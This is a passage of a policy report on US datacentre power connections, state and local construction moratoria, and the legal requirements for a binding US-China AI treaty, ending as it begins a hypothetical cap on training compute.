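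Rosner agreed with PJM that datacentres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but he thought state regulators had to make that rule. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* quoted him asking them for "clear rules" on who loses power first. He added that grid operators should first use all the voluntary cuts customers had offered.

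The states' authority over retail customers is a good legal reason for this division. But PJM's region shares one grid, so a shortage can affect all of it, and up to 14 regulators may now write different rules or none. In a state with no rule, households could lose power in an emergency while a datacentre nearby keeps running.

Only the plan's registry of customers that use at least 50 megawatts survived. It started on 12 October and records each site's location, its source of capacity and how quickly its demand will grow. PJM planned to share this information with states, utilities and federal regulators under confidentiality rules, according to its *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026). State regulators could use the registry to decide whose power to cut first, but PJM cannot use it to make that decision for them.

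The federal government has more power in an emergency. Warm weather and power plant maintenance left PJM short of supply that week, and the Energy Department issued an emergency order for 13 to 16 October. The order let PJM tell specified power plants to run and, as a last resort before the highest level of grid emergency, call on backup generators. It relieved the shortage for four days but did not decide who should pay for new supply or who should go without power.

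### What the six operators proposed

On 16 November, the six operators filed their main answers to FERC's June orders (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) found that the operators used similar tools, including size thresholds and upfront deposits, but that no single national approach was emerging.

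PJM and New York both use a threshold of 50 megawatts. New York also adds together the demand of sites within two miles of each other if they are close together on the grid, which makes it harder for a developer to stay under the threshold by splitting one project into several. The table compares four of the proposals on other points.

| Grid operator | Upgrade costs and security | Curtailment | Generation |
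|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | Owners of the transmission lines will propose terms separately | Customers on three new services must be able to cut their use within five minutes, and a second failure ends the service | A customer can subtract at most 50 megawatts of on-site generation from its grid use, with exemptions |
| Southwest Power Pool | The region pays up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less, and the customer pays the rest and posts security | Temporary interruptible service lasts up to seven years, and a separate service cuts use to zero when local prices pass $25 per megawatt-hour | No new rates for datacentres beside power plants |
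| New York | Customers sign security agreements, and the operator publishes summaries of the upgrades | Customers choose between firm service, interruptible service and drawing nothing from the grid | The definition of a large load includes datacentres beside power plants |
| New England | Customers pay for upgrades directly, provide credit support and owe a fee if they leave | Flexible service depends partly on prices, with a much higher trigger than $25 | Customers who want firm service must bring new supply |

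MISO, the Midwest's grid operator, proposed standard cost contracts and a public dashboard of upgrades. California's grid operator would leave local utilities in charge and add a temporary flexible connection.

If a 500-megawatt datacentre in the Southwest Power Pool needed $100 million of upgrades, the region would pay $25 million and the datacentre $75 million. In New England, the datacentre would pay for the upgrades directly and would also have to find new generation to get firm service.

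New England's proposal resembles the requirement that FERC had just rejected in PJM. New England's version applies to customers who choose firm service, which might make it easier to defend. But FERC will still have to decide whether a grid operator can make a retail customer's access depend on new generation without taking over a decision that belongs to the state.

### A 500-megawatt datacentre in PJM

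Suppose a developer wants to connect a 500-megawatt datacentre to a utility's high-voltage lines in PJM. The exact procedure varies by state and utility, but the project usually has to pass through these steps, some of which overlap:

| Step | Who carries it out | Who can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Request for service | The developer applies to the local utility | The utility, if it has a backlog or wants proof that the project is real, and the state commission, if it has not approved terms for large customers |
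| Grid study | The utility studies the connection and PJM checks the regional grid | Either of them, and other developers whose projects change the results |
| Contracts | The developer and utility agree on payments and security | Either of them, the state commission over retail terms, FERC over transmission terms, and consumer advocates who challenge the costs |
| Grid construction | The utility builds lines and substations | State authorities that approve routes, landowners who object, and equipment manufacturers |
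| New generation | A power company builds or expands a plant | PJM's studies, state siting authorities, lenders and equipment manufacturers |
| First power | The utility tests and energises the site | The utility, or PJM if the grid cannot yet carry the full load |

The developer also needs local zoning approval and building permits. The Energy Secretary does not normally make any of the decisions in the table. FERC can require grid operators to study requests on clear terms, but it cannot make a state approve a power plant or make a manufacturer deliver a transformer sooner.

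PJM's November filing would shorten the second step. PJM would study datacentres and power plants together in a 12-month cycle, instead of separately as it does today. It wants some of the changes to take effect on 16 March 2027. Even if the new studies could start that day, the developer would not have a result until about March 2028, and the utility would still have to build any required upgrades.

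The developer could get some power earlier through interim service. The utility would connect the datacentre before finishing all the upgrades, provided that the datacentre could reduce its use within five minutes of being told to. If it failed to, PJM would suspend the service for 120 days. An operator could prepare by installing batteries or arranging to move some computing to another site, although an AI company in the middle of a large training run might find the interruption expensive.

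A datacentre built beside a power plant would need less electricity from the grid. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to create new services for this arrangement. Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) describes how a 1,000-megawatt customer with 900 megawatts of generation could buy just 100 megawatts of firm service. PJM would plan for only that amount. But if the plant broke down, the customer would have to cut its use instead of drawing the missing 900 megawatts from the grid.

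### National and regional rules

The best argument for a national rule is that it could cover places the six orders do not. Much of the South-east and West, including Atlanta and Phoenix, two of the largest datacentre markets, has no regional grid operator. A rule for all transmission owners under FERC's authority would cover utilities there, although FERC has little authority over the main Texas grid. National standards could also stop developers from choosing a region because it lets them pass more of their costs to other customers.

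Regional rules can fit the way each market works. PJM buys capacity years in advance, so it can offer a service that limits how much capacity it buys for a datacentre. The Southwest Power Pool declined to offer that service because it has no central capacity market. A detailed national rule would need exceptions for differences like this.

Regional rules may also be more likely to survive a legal challenge. Under Wright's proposal, FERC would have standardised connections for retail customers across the country, and after *Loper Bright* a court would decide for itself whether the Federal Power Act allows that. In the June orders, FERC claims narrower authority, over how transmission providers study and charge for their service. Opponents can still challenge that claim, possibly six times, as FERC rules on each operator's proposal.

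In a September article summarised by Mondaq (2026), the economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive think the regional approach will probably fail. They argue that datacentres are too large and risky to fit rules designed for ordinary public service, and that grid operators are neither independent nor disinterested. The second objection has some force because the members who help operators develop proposals include utilities and generators, which can gain or lose money from the result. Makholm and Olive see promise in states without regional operators, where regulators can plan for datacentres separately from other customers, but they do not conclude that one federal rule would work better.

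Consumer advocates, by contrast, are concerned about costs. Advocates from five states said FERC's June order to PJM failed to address who would pay for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). On 30 November, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel and other groups asked FERC to postpone PJM's December capacity auction because datacentres could push up bills (Monterose, 2026, *Watchdogs Urge FERC To Address Data Center Cost Concerns*). A national rule that only made connections faster would not address these concerns.

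The regional approach has been slow so far. More than a year after Wright's request, developers in PJM were still waiting for final rules. The Southwest Power Pool moved faster because it had begun its reforms before the June orders, and FERC had already approved some of those reforms.

### A pledge to pay

The White House has also used a voluntary commitment to deal with costs, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which it introduced on 4 March 2026. Under the pledge, companies promise to "build, bring, or buy" new generation for their datacentres and pay its full cost. By August the listed signatories were 23 governors and 282 utilities, cooperatives and datacentre companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

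Officials have tried to turn this promise into binding terms. In October the Energy Department told FERC that under the pledge, datacentres "must fund" the generation and related infrastructure they require. Howland (2026) reports in *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* that the department urged PJM to revise its capacity purchase to match. PJM said it would file a revision by 29 October. The department could argue for the new terms, but FERC would decide whether they were just and reasonable.

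PJM had already cited the pledge in support of its August plan, which would have defined what counted as new capacity and made datacentres that didn't bring any lose power first. When FERC rejected those rules, the companies' promise remained, but PJM had no equivalent rule to enforce it. State commissions could still write the promise into the retail terms that datacentres must accept. The 23 governors who signed may encourage this, though many commissions do not take orders from a governor.

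### Going around the grid

Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own electricity. A datacentre with its own gas plant and no grid connection does not need a PJM study or transmission service. But it needs a reliable fuel supply and spare generators, because it cannot draw on the grid when a turbine fails.

Many developers want on-site generation and a grid connection for backup. This can shift costs to other customers if the datacentre pays for little grid service but relies on the grid when its own plant fails. In June FERC largely upheld a 50-megawatt threshold in PJM's rules on subtracting on-site generation from grid use, as National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026) explains. FERC exempted some factories whose generators also supply heat for production, because those factories stop when their generators do, and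 so draw no extra power.

Makholm and Olive also point to the restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center, as a way around the usual connection process. Few closed power plants are suitable for restarting, so this approach cannot supply most new datacentres.

Generating power on site reduces FERC's role, but states keep much of theirs. A gas plant usually needs a state air permit, and many states give local utilities the exclusive right to sell retail electricity in their areas. An outside company that builds a plant to supply a datacentre may therefore need the state's permission to sell power to it.

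## State and local control over datacentre construction

A datacentre needs land, water and building permits as well as electricity, and cities, counties and states control most of these. In 2026 some of them used that control to slow construction that the White House wanted to speed up. The most important case was Texas, which has more operating datacentres than any state but Virginia. About a quarter of the country's planned AI construction is in Texas, according to a CNN figure cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026).

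### A grid outside federal control

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. Its lines stay inside Texas and have only a few controlled links to other grids. FERC's power over transmission and wholesale prices depends on electricity moving between states, so it normally regulates neither in ERCOT, though it enforces reliability standards there. The Public Utility Commission of Texas, whose members the governor appoints, regulates transmission and wholesale prices instead. FERC's June orders on large customers therefore did not apply to ERCOT.

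In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, called Texas the epicentre of AI development. On 3 August 2026, facing re-election and growing public anger about datacentres, Abbott (2026) told the commission and ERCOT to audit every datacentre seeking a grid connection before approving any more. He wrote that ERCOT was considering requests for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times its record peak demand, and that datacentres made up about 90 per cent of those requests. Each project had to disclose its owners, public subsidies, sources of power and water, and measures to limit noise and traffic.

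ERCOT responded the same day by halting its first group study of large customers, known as Batch Zero. It also stopped approving the start-up of datacentres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. The three main exemptions were datacentres under construction that already had approval to connect, datacentres that generated all their own power, and parts of Texas on other grids, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). About 50 counties, including El Paso, are outside ERCOT, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

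Abbott's officials had less authority than his letter implied. According to Holland & Knight's *Data Center Industry Responds In Wake Of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (2026), they conceded to a state House committee on 19 August that they had no explicit power over community matters such as noise and water, and would rely on what developers volunteered. Developers still had a strong reason to answer because Abbott had threatened to deny them a grid connection. By 5 November, ERCOT had responses from 93 per cent of 465 projects.

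### Whether the Texas pause has ended

Abbott ordered a second pause on 21 September, telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for datacentres until ERCOT finished its review. Campaigners noticed in October that some construction permits were still going through. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reported that the agency suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system.

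The permit pause ended in mid-November, after Abbott's office told the agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information on community impacts. The agency soon issued an air pollution permit for SpaceX's planned $24 billion datacentre at Starbase, according to a Politico report cited by FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

The grid pause appears to have continued. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public notice lifting it as of 28 November. A developer with a new environmental permit may therefore be able to start building but not to draw power from the grid. ERCOT must report its findings by 10 December, and the commission plans to discuss them a week later.

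Texas Governor Greg Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised an immediate moratorium on new datacentres until the Legislature passed stronger protections. John Hall, who runs an environmental research centre in Houston, said in Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) that she could largely extend the existing pause on her own. But she will probably need votes from both parties to end the industry's tax breaks or give communities more say, because Republicans still control the state Senate.

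Some Republicans may agree to new rules. *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* (Energy News Beat) reported that Senator Charles Perry had filed a bill on cooling, water reporting, grid use and tax abatements with 15 joint authors, enough for a Senate majority. The bill's rules would take effect in September 2027. Hinojosa has said she does not think she can stop projects already approved.

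### What a request for power is worth

The 474 gigawatts requested in ERCOT's queue are far more than datacentres in Texas will need soon. A developer can apply in several places and build in only one, or apply before it has found a tenant, a lender or equipment. The commission's chairman, Thomas Gleeson, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

ERCOT used to study each request separately. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* explains that ERCOT designed this process for 40 to 50 projects but received 225 new requests in 2025. By the time it finished one study, other requests nearby had often made the results out of date. Under Batch Zero, ERCOT would study the most advanced projects together.

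To enter the group, most developers had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). A 500-megawatt datacentre would have had to post $25 million, which is enough to discourage a purely speculative request. ERCOT then sorted the projects in September:

| ERCOT's decision | Projects | Gigawatts requested |
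|---|---|---|
| Top tier of the study | 204 | 66.4 |
| Second tier of the study | 158 | 127.9 |
| Excluded from the study | 373 | 302.2 |

The list was preliminary and does not match the August queue exactly. The top tier alone equals almost three-quarters of ERCOT's record demand of just over 90 gigawatts, but those projects were not certain to be built either. ERCOT still had to check that they were ready for construction, for example by asking for a lease or deed and permits, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026).

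### Permission from a city or county

Local powers vary widely between states. In Texas, cities can use zoning to keep a datacentre out of an area, but counties usually cannot. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that nearly half of the datacentres planned in the state were outside city limits, compared with 12 per cent of existing ones.

| What a project needs | Who usually decides | What this means in rural Texas |
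|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City or county | Most counties have no zoning power |
| Site plan and building permits | City or county | Counties have only the powers the Legislature gives them |
| Water | Local utility or water district | A refusal can hold up a project |
| Property tax abatement | City, county or other local taxing body | A refusal makes a project more expensive but does not prohibit it |
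| Air and stormwater permits | State environmental agency, under federal and state law | The county cannot issue or withhold them |
| Grid connection | Utility, grid operator and state regulator | ERCOT and the state commission control the process |

Hood County, south-west of Fort Worth, shows how little a county can do with these powers. Developers have proposed eight datacentres there on more than 7,600 acres. County commissioners twice considered a six-month moratorium in February 2026. On the day of the first vote, state senator Paul Bettencourt asked the Texas attorney general to investigate any county that tried one, and both attempts failed.

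The commissioners then tried stricter planning rules, relying on a 1999 law that lets the county protect its watershed. They cut the share of a site that buildings and parking could cover from 50 to 10 per cent. They also revoked their approval of one datacentre's concept plan after a local water board refused to supply the site. Developers sued the county twice. A district court dismissed one lawsuit without settling how much power counties have over datacentres, and the case went to appeal, according to Texas Policy Research's *The Hood County Data Center Lawsuit*.

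Hill County approved a one-year pause on datacentre construction on 12 May, apparently the first by a Texas county. Robert Paterson, a land-use professor, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Texas had no good test case for such a pause, but that Hill County was on "good grounds" because its pause was temporary and officials wanted to study risks to health and safety. A developer sued for $100 million, and on 4 June, before any court ruling, the commissioners replaced the pause with a checklist for developers. The county's chief official told Goldenstein (2026) that the pause had still driven away some of the less honest developers.

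### Which moratoria took effect

Local pauses spread quickly elsewhere, and by August at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause new datacentres (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Legislators in 14 states had considered a statewide pause by June (Rockefeller Institute of Government, 2026), but few of the bills made much progress.

| Place | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
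|---|---|---|
| New York | Governor's order pausing projects over 50 megawatts for up to a year | Enacted 14 July |
| Texas | Governor's pause on grid approvals | Enacted 3 August, with no public sign that it has ended |
| Texas | Governor's pause on environmental permits | Enacted 21 September, ended in November |
| Maine | Bill pausing projects over 20 megawatts until November 2027 | Vetoed 24 April |
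| Hill County, Texas | One-year pause on construction | Enacted 12 May, rescinded 4 June |
| Hood County, Texas | Six-month pause | Rejected twice in February |
| New Mexico | Governor-elect's promised pause and several bills | Planned for January 2027 |

Maine's governor, Janet Mills, supported a moratorium in principle but wanted an exemption for a $550 million datacentre at a former paper mill in Jay. *Gov. Mills Vetoes Maine Data Center Ban* (Mishler, 2026) reports that she said she would have signed the bill with the exemption. She did sign a separate law that excludes datacentres from a state tax incentive programme.

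New York's Legislature passed a 12-month freeze on permits in June (Dalban, 2026, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). Governor Kathy Hochul imposed her own pause by executive order the following month. Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, called Hochul's pause the first statewide moratorium.

New Mexico may be the next state to restrict datacentre construction. Its governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to pause new large projects on her first day in office, and legislators are considering a moratorium of about 18 months, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). Representative Nathan Small, an early supporter of Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus in the state for Oracle and OpenAI, now backs a moratorium. One of the moratorium's original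 sponsors fears that recent supporters like Small will weaken the rules that follow it.

### How many projects opponents have stopped

The most widely quoted count comes from the research firm Data Center Watch, whose *Q1 2026* (2026) reported that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March. That roughly matched the firm's total for all of 2025. The $130 billion combines projects that will never open with projects that may open a few months late, so it does not measure lost construction.

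Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, estimates how many datacentre projects will miss their planned completion dates. Developers planned to complete 140 projects in 2026, with a combined demand of 16 gigawatts. The firm expected 30 to 50 per cent of them to run late because of power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition, according to Hiar's *Data center construction delays grow* (2026). Sightline's database then included only nine cancelled projects, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported, so most of the disruption it found was delay.

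Cleanview tracks datacentre projects through state environmental permits, company websites and investor presentations. It recorded three times as many planned datacentres in late August as in mid-March, and more than twice as many operating ones (Construction Dive, 2026). Companies can hardly have doubled the number of operating datacentres in five months, so much of the increase probably reflects better tracking. Even so, these figures show little sign that opposition had stopped the national expansion.

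### What residents fear and developers promise

Residents worry that datacentres will raise their electricity bills, use scarce water and bring constant noise to quiet areas. In Hood County, one family could live about 600 yards from a 2,100-acre campus. A Gallup poll in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed datacentres in their communities. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and datacentres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate in November.

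Developers offer tax revenue and jobs. One told Hood County that its project could add $5 billion to $20 billion to the local tax base. But some developers there asked the county to waive their property taxes, which would reduce that benefit. Most of the jobs are temporary. One proposal would employ 2,000 people at the peak of construction and 220 permanently.

The strength of the water objection varies between projects. According to a local water board's minutes, the largest Hood County campus would use 150,000 gallons a day once running, about as much as 500 households. Its developer says the true figure for all three of his datacentres is below 50,000. Either amount is modest for a county of 62,000 people, though several such projects could strain an aquifer. The commissioners' complaint about missing information was stronger, because six of the seven proposals they received included no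 estimate of power use.

The Trump administration and many governors argue that the country needs datacentres to win the AI race with China, according to the Associated Press' *Nation's first state moratorium on data centers vetoed by Maine's governor* (2026). That is a reason to have enough computing power nationally, but not a reason for any particular town to host it. Trump has accepted part of the residents' case on cost, saying in January that datacentres must "pay their own way", S&P Global reported.

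People also tend to favour whichever level of government is likely to agree with them. After the veto in Maine, an industry lobbyist told Mother Jones (*Why Maine's governor killed an pioneering data center moratorium*, 2026) that a statewide ban would have stopped local communities from competing for projects they wanted. But in Hood County, where many residents did not want the projects, a developer argued that the county had no power even to demand a concept plan.

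### Federal land, faster reviews and money

The President cannot order a county to approve a datacentre, but he can offer developers federal land. On 14 January 2025 President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which told the Defense and Energy departments to find federal sites for large AI datacentres and lease them to private companies. The companies would pay to build the datacentres and to supply them with clean power.

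Trump replaced that order on 23 July 2025 with Executive Order 14318. He kept the idea of using federal land, dropped the clean-power conditions, and told the Commerce Department to support large projects with loans, grants or tax incentives. The Energy Department had identified 16 possible sites that spring and advanced four of them in July: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It then sought private developers, who would still have to arrange leases, finance and power.

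Building on federal land avoids some local vetoes, because local zoning does not normally bind the federal government there. A private tenant has less certain protection. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let a state require an environmental permit from a company mining in a national forest. A datacentre on federal land may also need a local utility to connect it to the grid.

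Trump also told agencies to shorten environmental reviews. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their own major decisions, such as granting a permit or a large loan. Trump wanted more exemptions for datacentres, including a presumption that no review is necessary when federal money covers less than half of a project's cost. This helps projects that need a federal decision, but a company building on private land with private money often does not need one, so its main obstacles are still state and local.

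Congress could override local zoning by giving datacentres a federal approval similar to the one for interstate gas pipelines. Under the Natural Gas Act, a company with federal approval for an interstate pipeline can take the land it needs, and the Supreme Court held in *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021) that this includes land owned by a state. Members who voted to give datacentres such an approval would have to defend that vote to constituents who mostly do not want a datacentre nearby. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill that would instead pause construction nationwide, according to Axios' *These states don't want data centers in their backyards* (2026).

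### When one state disagrees with the national plan

A federal plan to slow AI by limiting datacentres would fail if it depended on every state's cooperation. Companies could build in whichever state still welcomed them and sell the resulting models everywhere else. Texas would be an especially large gap in any plan that relied on FERC. Developers there could also avoid Abbott's pause by generating all their power on site. A federal statute that regulated developers directly would close these gaps, because it would apply wherever they built.

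A plan to speed up AI needs only enough states willing to host datacentres. If New York refuses a project, it may move to Ohio or Virginia with some delay. A refusal matters more in a state with plenty of available land and power, such as Texas. If Hinojosa extends the pause in January and other governors follow, developers will have fewer places to build, and four federal sites cannot replace all the lost locations.

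## What a binding AI treaty would need from the United States

A federal statute could cover every AI developer in the United States but none in China. Many people who want to slow AI down or make it safer therefore hope for an agreement between the two governments. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to tell each other about AI incidents, but neither promise limits what a company may build. A limit enforceable in American courts would need votes in Congress, rules from an agency, and a lawful way for inspectors to enter private buildings.

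### What Washington and Beijing agreed

President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House then published a fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announcing a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the same two items in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

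The two governments wrote separate accounts, which differ. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese account omits this and calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Disagreeing about a name is harmless, but they could just as easily disagree about what counts as an incident, which neither account defines.

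Trump had not sought more than this. Before the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that seventeen Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen, asked him to go further and seek a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use advanced models, with technical means of checking compliance. They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development.

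Two other Democrats, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey, made a narrower request. They wanted Xi to promise that humans would control every decision to launch nuclear weapons, according to National Herald's *US lawmakers want Trump to seek China’s pledge on human control*. Congress had written that principle into American policy in the defence act for 2025. Xi had affirmed it with President Biden in November 2024, but only in a political statement, and two years later members of Congress still wanted a commitment.

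Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), was more general. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control and guard against its safety risks, with no mention of military decisions. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

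The incident channel would also require substantial domestic work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. No federal statute requires American developers to report such incidents, though Trump's Super Intelligence Force is considering a requirement. California's SB 53 requires some reports, but they go to a state office.

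### Why none of this is binding

An international agreement is binding if the governments intended to create legal obligations, whatever they call the document. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice treated the signed minutes of a meeting as a binding agreement because they recorded definite commitments. The September announcements contain little that a court could treat the same way. Each government described the outcome in its own words, and the phrase "exchange views" is so loose that almost any meeting would satisfy it. The promise to open an incident channel is more definite, but it has no deadline, reporting threshold or stated consequence for failing to report.

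The November understanding is weaker still, since the military promise rests on one official's description of a conversation. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, says that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The Shenzhen meeting did not produce one either.

A signed agreement between the United States and China would not by itself bind OpenAI or Google. International law would oblige the United States to keep the agreement, but an American court or agency could enforce it against a company only if domestic law allowed that.

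### Four routes to an agreement

An American President can make a promise to another country in four main ways:

| Route | Votes needed in Congress | Force inside the United States | How a later President can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of senators present, or 67 if all vote | Federal law if courts can apply it directly, otherwise none without a statute | Usually alone, by following the exit clause, unless Congress has restricted withdrawal |
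| Agreement approved by statute | A majority in each chamber, and usually 60 senators to end a filibuster | The statute binds companies if it gives them duties | Probably alone, but the statute remains until Congress repeals it |
| Agreement on the President's own authority | None | Very little outside the President's own constitutional powers | Alone |
| Political commitment | None | None | At any time, without breaking international law |

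Governments have used all four routes for serious matters. Trade agreements usually take the statutory route. In 1993, the House approved the law implementing the North American Free Trade Agreement by 234 votes to 200, and the Senate approved it by 61 to 38. The Senate vote was five votes short of the two-thirds needed for a treaty. Congress had agreed in advance to vote on trade agreements without amendments or a filibuster, and it could do the same for an AI agreement.

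Congress can also approve arms control agreements by statute. It used a joint resolution to approve a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act requires either a treaty or a statute for any agreement that limits American armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. If an AI agreement restricted military models, a President who signed it alone would be acting against the expressed will of Congress, the situation in which Justice Jackson thought presidential power was weakest.

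A President could make the incident channel a legal commitment without a vote in Congress. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union created their crisis hotline through a memorandum that took effect when their representatives signed it. The executive branch can supply a hotline's equipment and staff if it has the money, without restricting any private company. But the President has no general power to impose a limit on AI training, which would restrict companies.

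Presidential agreements can occasionally displace state law. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court stopped California from enforcing a law on Holocaust-era insurance because it conflicted with a presidential policy of settling such claims with foreign governments. That precedent would be a poor fit for a President trying to override state AI laws through an agreement with China on AI training, because the Court later described its claims-settlement decisions as based on a narrow and very old practice.

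Political commitments are the quickest to make and to abandon. The State Department considered the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to be one. President Barack Obama joined it without a treaty vote, and Trump left it in 2018. A reporting law that Congress strengthened in 2022 entitles it to the text of binding agreements and significant non-binding documents, but doesn't give it a vote on them.

### What a treaty can do inside the country

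A ratified AI treaty might not bind companies immediately, even though the Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows why. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican national, to death after police failed to tell him he could contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider his case and those of other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply.

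In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the Supreme Court decided, six to three, that Texas did not have to comply with the International Court of Justice's judgment, and Texas executed José Medellín that August. The United States had a duty under international law to comply, but the treaties behind that duty did not make the international court's judgments enforceable in American courts. Congress could have passed a statute to make them enforceable but had not. President Bush could not do so himself, because the power to turn such a treaty into domestic law belongs to Congress.

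An AI treaty would raise the same problem if it created an international body to judge violations. Suppose the body found that an American company had exceeded a limit on training. Without a statute, a federal judge would probably have no power to fine the company or stop the training run, even though the United States would be breaking its promise to China.

Congress has broad power to pass a statute implementing a treaty. After lower courts struck down a federal law protecting migratory birds as beyond Congress's power, the government made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri challenged the new law's hunting limits, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). If a treaty is valid, Congress can pass the laws needed to implement it, even on subjects it might not otherwise control.

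Congress would probably not need the treaty power recognized in *Missouri v. Holland* to limit AI training. Building a frontier model is an economic activity that draws on a national market for chips, electricity and staff, so Congress can regulate it under its power over interstate commerce. A treaty would therefore expand federal power less than the migratory bird treaty did in *Holland*, and would mainly add China's promise to adopt the same limit.

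*Bond v. United States* (2014) shows the risk of drafting a treaty's implementing statute too broadly. Carol Anne Bond, of Pennsylvania, spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband, and the woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, because its definition of a chemical weapon was worded broadly enough to cover what she had done.

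All nine justices sided with Bond. Six read the statute narrowly because they did not think Congress had clearly meant to turn a local assault into a chemical weapons crime. The other three would have limited the treaty power or the statutes that rest on it. The majority did not overrule *Holland*. Judges could easily read a ban on "dangerous AI activity" just as narrowly, but they would have much less to interpret if the statute set a numerical threshold for training operations and applied it to everyone.

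No treaty can override the Bill of Rights, as a plurality of the Court explained in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). The government would still need to respect the Fourth Amendment when it searched a datacentre and the Fifth if it took a company's property.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention reached private companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for an AI treaty because it put duties on an industry that mostly serves peaceful purposes. Ordinary factories make and use chemicals that could also be used in weapons. The convention requires governments to declare many of these factories and open them to international inspectors, who check that the chemicals go where the owners claim.

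The United States signed the convention in January 1993, in the last days of George H. W. Bush's presidency, and President Bill Clinton sent it to the Senate that November. Supporters called off a vote planned for September 1996 because they feared defeat. The Senate consented on 24 April 1997, by 74 votes to 26, five days before the convention took effect.

Senators attached 28 conditions. One required the government to get a warrant if a company refused an inspection. For a routine inspection, a magistrate could issue an administrative warrant. For a "challenge" inspection, which another country can demand when it suspects cheating, the government would need a criminal warrant based on probable cause. Another condition barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad.

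The treaty did not bind American chemical companies until Congress passed a law to carry it out, as part of a large spending bill, on 21 October 1998. The statute imposed duties on companies, set penalties for violations, and let companies seek compensation from the United States if inspectors took their trade secrets. It also let the President refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, which weakened the treaty's provisions for access. The Commerce Department issued its rules on 30 December 1999, and industry inspections began in 2000.

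The United States had therefore belonged to the convention for about three years before it could meet its obligations concerning industry. It missed the deadline for declaring its chemical plants, while other members were already receiving inspectors. The industry did not cause the delay. Its main trade association supported the convention, partly because non-members would face restrictions on trade in certain chemicals.

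### A treaty that caps training

Suppose that the United States and China agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Both governments must declare their large datacentres and admit an international team to inspect them. The American side would go through these steps:

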